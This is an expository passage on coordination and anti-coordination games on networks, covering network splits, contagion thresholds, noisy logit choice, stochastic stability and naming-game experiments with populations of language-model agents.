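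Splits generally last more easily when agents give more weight to the actions they see than to the opinions they hear. Aghbolagh and colleagues simulated two groups of ten agents joined by two links, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. All but a few agents started on their group's side, and the population still settled into a split between the groups.

Liang and colleagues look for the opposite outcome, where two groups start fully split and end in consensus. The winning group must be cohesive and the losing group must not be. In their example, with two groups of 15, β = 0.6 and λ = 0.8, their formula requires each agent in the winning group to have more than about 62% of its link weight inside the group, and each agent in the losing group to have less than about 38%. The losing group here is hardly a community, since its members give more weight to the other group than to each other.

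These results suggest AI agents that exchange arguments may be less likely to stay split than agents that only observe each other's choices. But the evidence comes from proofs and simulations with chosen weights, and a language model may respond to an argument in ways that averaging opinions doesn't capture.

Cohesive groups can also sustain a split when agents don't calculate best responses. In *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017), agents express one of two opinions and learn from their neighbours' reactions. Agreement raises the value an agent gives the opinion it expressed, and disagreement lowers it. These values approach the payoffs of a coordination game, so cohesive groups are enough to make a split stable. This learning process is closer to training on feedback than to myopic revision, which makes it less likely that splits depend on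 agents observing their neighbours' latest actions and responding exactly.

### How much the starting state matters

Suppose some agents start out playing a new action, 1, while everyone else plays 0. If each of the starting agents has at least a share r of its links to others in the starting group, none of them will switch back, so the number of agents playing 1 never falls. Action 1 stops spreading when the agents still playing 0 form a (1 − r)-cohesive group, meaning that each has at least a share 1 − r of its links to others in the group. If no such group exists among the agents that start on 0, action 1 spreads to the whole population.

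Morris uses this to find a very large network's contagion threshold, the highest r at which an action can spread from a limited group to everyone.

| Network | Contagion threshold | How much a match on the new action must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| A line, each agent linked to two others | 1/2 | At least as much as a match on the old one |
| A grid, each agent linked to eight others, including diagonals | 3/8 | At least 1.67 times as much |
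| A grid, each agent linked to four others | 1/4 | At least 3 times as much |
| A line of fully linked groups of four, each agent also linked to one agent in each neighbouring group | 1/5 | At least 4 times as much |

The threshold is never above 1/2, so an action with a lower payoff can't take over from a small start in this way. An action with a higher payoff can also fail to spread. For example, a message format that makes each match worth twice as much (r = 1/3) would spread along a line of agents, but not through the groups of four.

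When agents start in a random state, whether they reach consensus depends partly on chance. Suppose each of the eight agents in the two groups of four starts on 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agents then revise one at a time in random order. Across all 256 starting states, the probability of ending in a split is 46% at r = 0.5, 23% at r = 0.3, and zero at r = 0.2. If every agent were linked to every other, the probability would be zero at any threshold.

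With more groups, consensus becomes less likely. At r = 0.5, ten groups of four joined only by single links would settle almost independently, and all ten would probably agree less than 1% of the time. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) finds a similar difficulty in large random networks, where the number of partially coordinated equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Best response can get trapped in one of these equilibria, although occasional random errors may eventually free it.

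Copies of one model are unlikely to start at random, because of their baseline similarity. If each of the eight agents has a 90% chance of starting on 1, the chance of a split at r = 0.5 falls from 46% to about 5%. The incentive to coordinate is the same in both cases, so predicting action monoculture also requires knowing the starting state, the network and the threshold.

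## Does anti-coordination produce a diverse population?

In an anti-coordination equilibrium, agents mostly differ from their neighbours. But the population isn't always diverse, because nearly all the agents can share one neighbour and make the same choice to differ from it.

An anti-coordinating agent on action 1 stays there if at least a share 1 − r of its links lead to agents on action 0. An agent on action 0 stays there if at least a share r of its links lead to agents on action 1. At r = 0.5, every agent in an equilibrium therefore has at least half its links to agents on the other action, so at least half of all links in the network connect agents on different actions.

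The guarantee is weaker at other thresholds. Suppose there are m links of equal weight, and D of them join different actions. If the agents on 1 have d₁ links between them, counting a link twice when both its agents play 1, then D ≥ (1 − r)d₁. In the same way, D ≥ r d₀ for the agents on 0. Since d₁ + d₀ = 2m, it follows that

D ≥ 2r(1 − r)m

This gives half the links at r = 0.5, but only 32% at r = 0.2.

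At r = 0.5, the equilibria are the locally maximal cuts of the network. These are the divisions into two groups in which no agent can increase the number of links between the groups by switching sides. A locally maximal cut can have far fewer links between the groups than the best cut. For example, if four agents in a square play 0, 0, 1, 1 in order, each matches one neighbour and differs from the other. No agent gains by switching alone, but only two of the four links connect agents playing different actions. All four would if the agents played 0, 1, 0, 1.

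### Ten agents around a hub

Suppose one agent at the centre of a star is linked to nine others, which have no links to each other. If the centre plays 1 and the others play 0, every agent differs from all its neighbours, so the potential is at its maximum, but 90% of the population plays the same action. The only other equilibrium is the same state with the actions swapped.

The table compares the star with two other networks of ten agents at r = 0.5.

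| Network | Agents on the more common action | Links that join different actions | Pairs of agents that act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 9 of 9 | 36 of 45 |
| Line, with actions alternating | 5 | 9 of 9 | 20 of 45 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 5 | 25 of 45 | 20 of 45 |

The fully linked network has the lowest share of links between different actions, but its population must split evenly. If k of its n agents play 1, an agent on 1 sees k − 1 others on 1, while an agent on 0 sees k. Nobody wants to switch if

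r(n − 1) ≤ k ≤ r(n − 1) + 1

With ten agents and r = 0.5, k must be 5. At r = 0.2, k must be 2, so 80% of the agents play 0. An agent then loses four times as much from a match on 1 as from a match on 0, so agents tolerate more neighbors who also play 0. So even in a fully linked network, the population splits almost equally only if the threshold is close to one half.

How small the minority can be depends on how links are distributed among agents. At r = 0.5, at least half of the majority's links lead to the minority, so the minority must have at least half as many links as the majority. If every agent has the same number of links, at least a third of the population must take each action. In the star, the centre has as many links as the other nine agents put together, so it can be the whole minority.

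Less extreme hubs have a similar effect. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* simulates best response among 30 agents with an average of four links each. With r = 0.37 and a few dominant hubs, the anti-coordinating agents most often settled with the hubs on one action and the other agents on the opposite one. In networks with tight clusters, each cluster usually contained both actions.

Without hubs, there can be a huge number of equilibria. The same paper counts 1,221,537 for a line of 50 anti-coordinating agents at r = 0.37, compared with two for coordinating agents. In each anti-coordination equilibrium on this line, an agent plays 1 exactly when neither neighbour does, so there are always one or two 0s between one 1 and the next. Each therefore has between 17 and 25 agents playing 1. The network and the threshold keep the population fairly diverse, but they do little to determine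 which agents play 1.

AI agents often work in a roughly star-shaped network. Suppose a lead agent writes code and nine reviewers test it with one of two tools, and the operator rewards each reviewer for using a different tool from the lead agent's. All nine will choose the same tool and miss whatever bugs it misses. This happens whether or not the lead agent responds to them.

The operator could fix this by adding nine links that connect the reviewers in a ring, and rewarding each reviewer for also differing from its two ring neighbors. At r = 0.5, a reviewer then uses the lead agent's tool if neither ring neighbor does, and the other tool otherwise. In every equilibrium, three or four reviewers use the lead agent's tool, so the more common tool has five or six users out of ten instead of nine.

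The reviewers also need to see each other's choices reliably. *Network games with heterogeneous players* considers agents that see only a random selection of their neighbours each time they revise. An anti-coordinating agent then settles permanently only if all its neighbours differ from it, because otherwise it will eventually see only neighbours that match it and switch. The star can settle this way, but a fully linked network of three or more agents can't, because two of them must always match. Agents in the fully linked network keep switching, although their overall split may stay fairly even.

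### Anti-coordination that is really coordination

Swapping the names of the centre's two actions in the star turns the anti-coordination game into a coordination game, because an agent that wanted to differ from the centre now wants to match it. The two equilibria are then the two consensus states. This may be why *Behavioral alignment in social networks* finds similar numbers of equilibria for both games in networks with dominant hubs.

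Renaming works whenever the agents can be divided into two groups so that every link runs between the groups, as in a line, a square or a star. Vanelli and colleagues treat this as a case of structural balance, where agents want to match everyone in their own group and differ from everyone in the other. They prove that such games always have an equilibrium and that agents can reach one by best responses, even if influence is one-way. This is why four anti-coordinating agents that observe each other one-way around a square have an equilibrium, while three in a one-way triangle don't.

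### More than two actions

With k actions to choose from, an anti-coordinating agent picks the one that is least common among its neighbours, assuming that all matches reduce its payoff equally. If each action is a colour, this is graph colouring, where the aim is to give linked agents different colours. Researchers have set colouring problems for groups of language models.

With k colours, at least one is used by no more than 1/k of an agent's neighbours. In equilibrium each agent uses the colour least common among its neighbours, so at least (k − 1)/k of the links join agents with different colours. That share is two thirds with three colours and 90% with ten. If there are more colours than any agent has neighbours, each agent can choose a colour that none of its neighbours uses, so in every equilibrium no two linked agents share a colour.

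More colours don't necessarily make the star diverse, though. With ten colours, the nine outer agents can use any colour except the centre's, so they may all differ from each other but have no reason to. If everyone starts on the same colour and the centre revises first, the centre changes colour and the other nine keep theirs. Copies of one model may well start on the same colour because of their baseline similarity. An operator who gives them more options won't get more variety unless something also rewards them for differing from each other.

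### When some agents want to match and others want to differ

When influence is mutual and agents revise their choices one at a time, a population made up entirely of conformists or entirely of nonconformists eventually settles. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, prove that such a population almost surely settles even when revisions are partly synchronised. They conclude that if a population with mutual influence never settles, something else must be responsible, such as imitation or a mixture of the two types.

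The simplest mixture is one agent of each type, as in the game of matching pennies. Suppose A wants to match B, B wants to differ from A, and both play 0. B switches to 1, A follows, B switches back to 0, and A follows again, so they're back where they started and the cycle repeats. The game's only equilibrium is mixed, with each agent playing 1 with probability r. A monitoring agent that can watch only one of two servers and an intruder that wants to use the unwatched one are in much the same position.

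A larger mixed population can still have an equilibrium, because a cohesive group of coordinating agents can stay on one action whatever the others do. Let R be the set of coordinating agents and S the set of anti-coordinating ones. Write w_i for the total weight of agent i's links and w_i^R for the weight of those that lead to R. The condition that Arditti and colleagues give for an equilibrium with all of R on action 1 is

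w_i^R ≥ r w_i for every i in R

There is an equilibrium with all of R on action 0 if the same condition holds with 1 − r in place of r.

With the coordinating agents fixed on one action, the anti-coordinating agents respond only to each other and to neighbours that never change action. That game has a potential function, so the anti-coordinating agents eventually stop switching too.

*Network games with heterogeneous players* gives a similar condition for anti-coordinating agents. If they can be divided into two groups so that each agent has enough neighbours in the other group, they keep their actions whatever the coordinating agents do, and the coordinating agents settle on actions in response.

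One of Arditti and colleagues' examples has just three agents, all linked to each other, with r = 0.5. A and B are coordinating and C is anti-coordinating. A and B each have half their links to each other, which is just enough. Suppose A and B start on different actions:

| Switch | A (coordinating) | B (coordinating) | C (anti-coordinating) | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
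| B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B switches to action 1, matching A and C, and then C switches to action 0. A and B now each match one neighbour and differ from the other, so they face a tie and keep action 1. From any of the eight starting states, the three agents stop changing actions after at most two switches. At r = 0.4, the condition holds for action 1 but not for action 0, and in the only equilibrium A and B play 1 and C plays 0.

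So one coordinating and one anti-coordinating agent chase each other forever, but a second coordinating agent can be enough to stop them.

### An equilibrium that the agents may never reach

In larger networks, the agents may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Suppose there are two groups of four coordinating agents, with each agent linked to all the others in its group. One group plays 1 and the other plays 0. A ninth coordinating agent is linked to one member of each group and to a tenth agent, which is anti-coordinating and has no other neighbours. Let r = 0.5.

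The ninth agent's neighbours in the two groups cancel out, so it copies the tenth agent, which then switches to the other action. The two keep switching forever while the other eight stay where they are. Yet the game has an equilibrium in which all nine coordinating agents play 1 and the tenth plays 0. Arditti and colleagues describe a ten-agent network with the same problem.

They rule this out by requiring the coordinating agents to be indecomposable as well as cohesive. The definition now has to allow for the anti-coordinating agents. For every way of dividing R into two non-empty groups, R₀ on action 0 and R₁ on action 1, there must be an agent i for which one of these is true:

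- i is in R₁ and w_i^R₁ + w_i^S < r w_i
- i is in R₀ and w_i^R₀ + w_i^S < (1 − r) w_i

In other words, if the coordinating agents disagree, at least one of them would gain by switching, even if all its anti-coordinating neighbours choose the same action as it does. Under both conditions, some sequence of best responses leads from any starting state to an equilibrium in which the coordinating agents all agree. If agents revise one at a time in random order, they'll reach such an equilibrium with probability 1.

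For example, four fully linked coordinating agents meet both conditions at r = 0.5 if one of them is also linked to an anti-coordinating agent. The four always end up agreeing, and the anti-coordinating agent ends up on the other action. But the conditions are stricter than necessary. A, B and C in the three-agent example always settle, even though A and B aren't indecomposable, because C's support would be enough to keep A and B on different actions.

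Vanelli and colleagues extend these results to one-way influence. The anti-coordinating agents may then have no equilibrium among themselves, as in the one-way triangle, so the extended results separately require that these agents can settle once the coordinating agents' actions are fixed. Matching pennies meets this condition but fails the cohesion condition, because its only coordinating agent has no others to form a group with.

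### Large mixed populations

*Network games with heterogeneous players* proves that large random networks with few links per agent almost surely have no equilibrium if coordinating, anti-coordinating and stubborn agents are placed at random, with some stubborn agents on each action. The proof relies on a pair much like the ninth and tenth agents above, in which an anti-coordinating agent has two stubborn neighbours that cancel out and a coordinating neighbour with no other links. A large enough network almost surely contains such a pair.

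The lack of an equilibrium is less serious than it sounds. The pair's only other neighbours are stubborn, so its switching doesn't affect anyone else. A population of a million agents with one such pair has no equilibrium, even if every other agent has stopped switching.

For the population as a whole, the number of links between the two types is more informative. Let K_CC be the number of links between coordinating agents, K_AA the number between anti-coordinating agents, and K_CA the number between one type and the other. The paper approximates the population by the average behavior of each type, and finds that regular oscillations can occur only if

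K_CA > 2√(K_CC K_AA)

If K_CA is smaller than this, the approximation has a stable state in which all the coordinating agents choose the same action.

The right-hand side approximately equals the number of links between the types expected if agents linked without regard to type. If coordinating agents have a share p of all link ends, then out of m links about p²m join two coordinating agents, (1 − p)²m join two anti-coordinating agents, and 2p(1 − p)m join one of each. The last number equals 2√(K_CC K_AA). So oscillations require more links between the two types than chance would produce.

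Even then, the population may not oscillate. If anti-coordinating agents have a larger share of their links to their own type than coordinating agents do, the proportion of each type choosing each action can become steady, although individual agents may keep switching. In simulations with 1,000 agents and an average of 16 links each, populations followed the predicted paths closely, but the predictions became less accurate as the agents' thresholds varied more.

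AI systems could fall into either case. If most agents want to share a message format and a few want an uncrowded server, most links are probably between coordinating agents, and those agents are likely to settle on one action. Spam filters and the agents trying to evade them mostly respond to each other, so they are more likely to keep changing their actions.

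## What do random errors change, and how long does it take?

So far, we have assumed that an agent that revises always picks the action with the higher payoff. Language models and people don't always do so. Even rare errors can move a population out of an equilibrium that it would never leave under best response.

### Logit response

The usual model of noisy choice is logit response. An agent that would get u₁ from action 1 and u₀ from action 0 plays 1 with probability

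e^(b u₁) / (e^(b u₁) + e^(b u₀)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(u₁ − u₀)))

Here b is the precision of choice, not the built-in preference above. At b = 0 the agent picks each action with equal probability, and as b grows it comes closer to always playing its best response. Errors that lose more payoff are rarer. At b = 2, an agent picks the worse action 12% of the time if the error lowers its payoff by 1, but only 0.25% of the time if it lowers its payoff by 3.

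A language model picks each word by a formula of the same form, but the scores in that formula come from training and aren't payoffs in the game. So b has to be estimated from the model's behavior.

If the game has a potential function Φ and agents revise one at a time in random order, the long-run share of time the population spends in state x is proportional to e^(bΦ(x)). Lawrence Blume studied this kind of choice on networks in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). In *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games* (2018), Konno and Ioannides credit Blume with recognising that the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe magnets, can be read as the outcome of logit choice.

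To see why the formula holds, take two states x and y that differ only in agent i's action. When i revises, the probabilities of ending up in y and x are proportional to e^(b u_i(y)) and e^(b u_i(x)), respectively. So a move from x to y is e^(b[u_i(y) − u_i(x)]) times as likely as the reverse move. The potential changes by the same amount as i's payoff, so this ratio equals e^(b[Φ(y) − Φ(x)]).

Suppose the population's time in x and y is in the ratio e^(bΦ(x)) to e^(bΦ(y)). Moves from x to y are then as common as moves from y to x. If this ratio holds for every such pair of states, the shares of time don't change. Because errors can lead from any state to any other, only one set of shares stays constant, and the population approaches it from every starting state.

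As b grows, the population spends nearly all its time in the states with the highest potential. This prediction is much more specific than that of best response without errors, which can stop at any equilibrium. However, it depends on agents revising one at a time. Penna and Viennot note that the population may no longer favour those states once agents can revise at the same time.

In an anti-coordination game at r = 1/2, the favoured states are those with the fewest agreeing links. For example, the square of four agents stuck at 0, 0, 1, 1 has two agreeing links, while the alternating state 0, 1, 0, 1 has none. If each match lowers an agent's payoff by 1, the alternating state is e^(2b) times as likely as the stuck one. It's also easy to reach, because every agent in the stuck state faces a tie, and under logit response picks either action with equal probability. Here errors quickly make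 the population more diverse, but in other networks the best division can be much harder to reach.

### How long a split can last

Suppose each match has a payoff of 1 in the earlier example of two groups of four joined by one link. The potential is then the number of agreeing links. Each group has six internal links, so all 13 links agree in a consensus, and 12 agree when the two groups are split. In the long run, each consensus state is therefore e^b times as likely as each split state.

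To get from the split to a consensus, one whole group has to switch. The easiest way begins with E, the agent with a link to the other group:

| Agent switching | Agreeing links afterwards | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | |
| E | 10 | −2 |
| F | 9 | −1 |
| G | 10 | 1 |
| H | 13 | 3 |

Every path out of the split passes through a state with nine or fewer agreeing links, because at some point two members of a group have switched and two haven't, which leaves four links inside the group disagreeing. A state with nine agreeing links is e^(−3b) times as likely as the split, so the population rarely visits one, and the wait to leave the split grows roughly as e^(3b).

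The next table gives approximate average waits, and converts them into time by supposing that each agent revises once a minute.

| b | Chance that E errs when it revises | Consensus state compared with split state | Revisions before the split ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 7 times as likely | 900 | under 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.25% | 20 times as likely | 15,000 | 31 hours |
| 5 | 0.005% | 148 times as likely | 5.5 million | 16 months |

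The long-run forecast of consensus is strongest in the bottom row, but consensus also takes the longest to arrive there. If these agents started in a split, they would almost certainly stay split for the whole first month. Morris's condition and the starting state therefore predict that month better than the long-run distribution does.

Larger groups make the difference much larger. With two groups of eight, a consensus still has only one more agreeing link than the split, but the population has to lose 15 agreeing links to get there, so the wait grows as e^(15b).

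The population doesn't stay at a consensus forever either. To leave it, the population has to fall from 13 agreeing links to nine, which takes about e^b times as long as leaving the split, or nearly 200 years at b = 5. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) makes the point that behavior under persistent noise never really settles down. The population only spends more time in some states than in others.

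AI agents may reach the long run sooner than people because they can revise more often. If the eight agents revised once a second, the 16 months would shrink to about eight days.

### Which convention do rare errors select?

The two consensus states are equally likely in the long run only at r = 1/2. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) worked out which one is more likely when errors are very rare. In their models, agents usually play best responses but err with a small probability ε, however much payoff the error loses them. As ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in certain states, which Young called stochastically stable.

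Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, illustrate this with a game that has the following payoffs:

| | Neighbour plays 0 | Neighbour plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent plays 1 | 4 | 6 |

For AI agents, action 0 could be a strict data format that works very well if both sides use it and fails otherwise. Action 1 could be plain text, which any partner can more or less read. Everyone is better off if all play 0, but action 1 is an agent's best response once 40% of its neighbours play it, while action 0 requires 60%.

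An action is risk dominant if it is the best response when half the neighbours play it. With two actions, that means its threshold is below one half. Here action 1 is risk dominant, but all-0 is payoff dominant, which means it is the equilibrium with the higher payoffs. Under the simpler payoffs used earlier, where a mismatch is always worth zero, the risk-dominant action is also payoff dominant.

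Rare errors favour the risk-dominant action because a population needs fewer of them to switch to it than to switch away from it. Suppose ten agents are all linked to each other, and all revise at once in each round. If everyone is on 0 and four agents err in the same round, the other six see four of their nine neighbours (44%) on 1. That is enough for them to switch, and within two rounds everyone is on 1. Moving everyone from 1 to 0 takes seven simultaneous errors. After six, the agents that erred would still see 44% of their neighbours on 1 and switch back.

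If each agent errs independently in 1% of rounds, four or more agents err in the same round about once in 500,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. The population therefore spends over a million times as long on 1 as on 0, although everyone would earn more on 0.

Logit response also favours all-1 in this game. The potential tracks each agent's incentive to switch, and with these payoffs the state with the highest potential isn't the one in which agents earn the most.

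Other revision rules can lead agents to the better convention. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys models in which agents copy whoever is doing best, or can move to a different group of partners. In several of these, agents settle on the payoff-dominant action. An AI agent that reads a leaderboard and copies the top entry is closer to the copying models than to best response.

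### How the network sets the wait

Half a million rounds is already a long time for ten agents. With 100 fully linked agents, 40 would have to err in the same round, which happens about once in 10^52 rounds at an error rate of 1%. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes that history largely determines how a large population behaves when all its members interact with one another.

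Ellison also studied agents around a circle, each linked only to a few others nearby. Suppose each has two neighbours and action 1 is risk dominant, so that an agent does best to play 1 when at least one neighbour does. If two adjacent agents play 1, both will keep playing it. The agents on either side of the pair will switch to 1, and then so will the next ones. Action 1 spreads this way around a circle of any size.

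Even one error may be enough to move everyone to the risk-dominant action. Blume considers agents that revise in random order and make no further errors. On a line, the risk-dominant action spreads from a single agent to everyone with probability 2/3, because it survives if either of that agent's two neighbours revises before the agent does. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, the probability is 4/5 if r is below 1/4.

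Blume's argument also shows that players on a local network may all reach the risk-dominant action without errors. A large population that starts at random will almost certainly contain an adjacent pair playing that action, and on a line one such pair is enough for it to spread to everyone. Copies of one model that all start on the other action would still need an error before any of them switched.

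The fall in potential along the easiest path from all-0 to all-1 measures the obstacle under logit response. At r = 0.4, with a match on 1 worth 0.6 and a match on 0 worth 0.4, it is:

| Network | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, two neighbours each | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 8.4 | 804 |

Part of this difference arises because fully linked agents have more matches to lose. But when payoffs are averaged over neighbours instead of summed, the obstacle still grows from 0.9 to 8.1 in the fully linked network and stays at 0.4 on the circle.

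Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, extend this to general networks. They prove that when errors are rare, the time to reach the risk-dominant consensus from the worst starting state grows exponentially with the product of b and an obstacle of this kind. If agents have positions in space and link only to others nearby, the obstacle stays bounded as the population grows. In a random network where every agent has the same number of links, the obstacle grows in proportion to the population unless the risk-dominant action has a large enough advantage.

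So action 1 can spread slowly even in a network with few links. Its speed depends on whether it can advance without too many links between agents on 1 and agents on 0 at any one time. Montanari and Saberi find that the slowest parts are tightly linked groups with loose ties to the rest, like the two groups of four.

In small-world networks, which add some long-distance links to a grid, the outcome depends on how long the added links are. If they are mostly short, action 1 spreads through most of the network, and only small, tightly linked regions hold it up near the end. If enough are long, the obstacle again grows in proportion to the population.

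AI agents that share a forum can therefore keep using whichever format the first agents happened to use, while agents that each deal with a few nearby partners may move to the risk-dominant format fairly soon. Dall'Asta finds that full coordination can still be stochastically stable in the large random networks where best response can get trapped short of consensus. Agents that learn by reinforcement and weight past experience heavily can get trapped in the same way.

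The network has a different effect when agents choose a value from a continuous range, such as a price, and each moves towards its neighbours' average. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) finds that such agents agree faster when everyone is linked to everyone than when they are linked in a circle. They can all shift a little at a time, so no cluster of errors has to form first.

### When the error rate depends on the state

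To find which consensus rare errors select, Kandori, Mailath, Rob and Young count how many errors it takes to leave each one. A serious weakness of this method is that it works only if errors are about equally likely in both. Bergin and Lipman point out that error rates may differ. If errors are experiments, agents that all earn 8 have less reason to try something new than agents that all earn 6.

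Suppose that in the ten-agent example, agents err in 1% of rounds near all-1 but only 0.01% of rounds near all-0. Four errors near all-0 are then less likely than seven near all-1, so the population spends about 55 times as long on 0 as on 1. This reverses the forecast, even though the payoffs and best responses are the same.

Bergin and Lipman prove a much more general result, which covers any population with finitely many states and almost any model of how errors affect it. For every long-run pattern that could occur without errors, arbitrarily small error rates can produce a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In a coordination game with two consensus equilibria, that pattern could be all-0, all-1, or any division of time between them. Predicting which equilibrium rare errors will select therefore requires an assumption about how the error rates vary.

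If the error rate in each state is a fixed multiple of one common rate ε, the multiples don't affect which states are selected as ε goes to zero. To reverse the selection, errors near all-0 have to vanish faster than errors near all-1, for example as ε² rather than ε. But agents' actual error rates are above zero. At ε = 1%, dividing the rate by 100 gives 0.01%, the same as squaring it, so a fixed multiple can also reverse the forecast.

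One reply is to explain where errors come from. Van Damme and Weibull (1998) assume that avoiding errors takes effort, and that agents weigh this effort against the payoff they would lose. Errors are then rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, so the population still favours it. In the example, an agent that deviates alone from all-1 loses 6, while one that deviates alone from all-0 loses only 4. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that this result comes from assuming that agents focus on payoff losses, not from the effort of avoiding errors.

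So the disagreement is partly about whether agents err less when an error would reduce their payoff more, as logit response assumes, or when they are already doing well. For language models it could be neither, because a model may err more often when its log contains a confusing mixture of formats than when everyone has used the same one, whatever the payoffs. A long record of agreement might also make deviations steadily rarer. Bergin and Lipman report that Blume found many possible long-run outcomes in a model where the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it.

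This problem affects local networks less. Weidenholzer describes a result by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that in a large enough population with local links, the selected equilibrium essentially doesn't depend on the model of errors. A small cluster can spread the risk-dominant action however large the population is, but undoing that consensus takes more errors as the population grows, and eventually differences in error rates can't make up for the gap.

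### Errors that copies share

All these waiting times also depend on the assumption that agents err independently. If each copy of a model picks its words at random, the errors that come from those random choices are independent. But if the model tends to misread a certain kind of message, every copy that receives one may make the same mistake.

In the ten-agent example, suppose each agent still errs in 1% of rounds, but a tenth of its errors come from a shared cause that makes all ten err together. These shared errors happen once in 1,000 rounds on average, and each one moves the whole population from one consensus to the other. The wait to leave all-0 falls from 500,000 rounds to about 1,000, and the wait to leave all-1 falls from 860 billion rounds to about 1,000. The population now spends roughly half its time on each action, so risk dominance no longer predicts which action it plays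 more often.

A shared error may also favor one action. If it always makes the copies fall back on action 0, perhaps because that format was common in their training data, they will spend more than 99% of their time on 0. The model's default action then determines the convention, and the payoffs have little effect.

*Coalitional stochastic stability*, an economics paper on a related problem among people, argues that the standard method can give unrealistic results in games where groups may act together. Members of a coalition change their actions jointly because it benefits them, while copies of a model may do so without benefit. In both cases, counting individual errors overestimates how hard it is to leave an equilibrium.

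Shared errors have a more lasting effect on coordinating agents than on anti-coordinating ones. If a shared error moves all eight agents in the two groups of four to action 1, they reach consensus at once and best response keeps them there. If ten anti-coordinating agents are split evenly between two servers and a shared error moves them all to one server, five switches restore the even split, as long as the agents revise one at a time.

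## Do populations of language models settle as the theory says?

Researchers have tested the theory of coordination on populations of language models, mostly with the naming game. Agents meet in pairs, and each picks a word from a fixed list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole population, so a word can become universal only through these pairwise meetings. Luc Steels introduced the game in 1995 to study how a vocabulary could arise without anyone imposing it.

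In the versions for language models, a match is worth 100 points and a mismatch costs 50. If the partner says a particular word with probability p, an agent that chooses that word gets on average

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

So the best response is the word that the partner is most likely to say. With two words, the threshold is r = 1/2.

An agent in the naming game sees less than an agent in the theory, because each meeting shows it only one partner's word. Suppose every agent responds to the last word it heard by repeating it at its next meeting. When an agent with word A meets an agent with word B, each leaves with the other's word. The number of agents with each word therefore never changes, and a population that starts divided never agrees. To agree, the agents need something more, such as a longer memory.

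### A shared word, but not a random one

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the game with a list of ten letters. The prompt described each agent's last five meetings but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger group. Each group ran on one of four models released between July 2023 and July 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

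With all four models, the groups came to share one letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 population rounds (an agent plays once or twice per round on average). Groups of 200 agents and groups with 26 letters to choose from also agreed. The theory predicts this for coordinating agents that can all meet each other.

Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, though each should win about equally often because the payoffs treat all letters alike. In some cases, the agents preferred a letter before interacting. When the list contained the whole alphabet, for example, most agents chose A first, and their groups always settled on A. With a list of ten letters that left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents had no significant preference in their first choice, but their groups still favored certain letters.

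Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens by giving Llama 3.1 just two letters, Q and M. In its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. After one meeting, agents behaved almost exactly like the word-swappers above. Those that had matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that hadn't switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. A preference for M appeared only after two meetings:

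| Agent's own letters, in order | Partners' letters, in order | Chance that the agent says M next |
|---|---|---|
| M, Q | Q, Q | 0.4% |
| Q, M | M, M | 100% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% |
| Q, M | M, Q | 54.9% |

The bottom two rows are mirror images, with Q and M swapped. The agent followed its latest partner 84.8% of the time when that partner said M but only 45.1% when it said Q, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have followed equally often in both rows. Across the most likely memories, the agent now chose M 56.3% of the time, so other agents heard M more often, which gave them a reason to say it too.

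The theory can represent a built-in preference as a shift in an agent's threshold, but here the size of the preference depends on what is in the agent's memory. An operator who measures baseline similarity before the agents interact can therefore miss the preference completely.

The theory also predicts that both consensus states are equilibria, but with Llama 3.1, one of them wasn't stable. When every agent started with a memory full of the weaker letter, the group moved to the stronger one by itself.

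### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used a set-up much closer to one-at-a-time best response. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of every other agent's current choice and then chose again. The two options had meaningless names, k and z, which the researchers kept swapping at random to cancel any preference for one of them. The agents had no memory, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

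Nearly all of the ten models they tested tended to follow the majority anyway. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents on it minus the share on the other. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

This is a logit response. If an agent's payoff were the share of the others that it matches, its gain from choosing the first option would be m, and its precision of choice would be 2β. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. (It has nothing to do with the weight on opinions in the earlier model.)

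A group needs a β above 1 to keep any majority at all. When m is small, agents that revise produce an average lead of about βm, so a lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. Complete agreement takes more. When everyone else agrees, an agent makes the other choice with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N e^(−2β) dissenters at a time. That number is below one only if

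β > ½ ln N

This works out at about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

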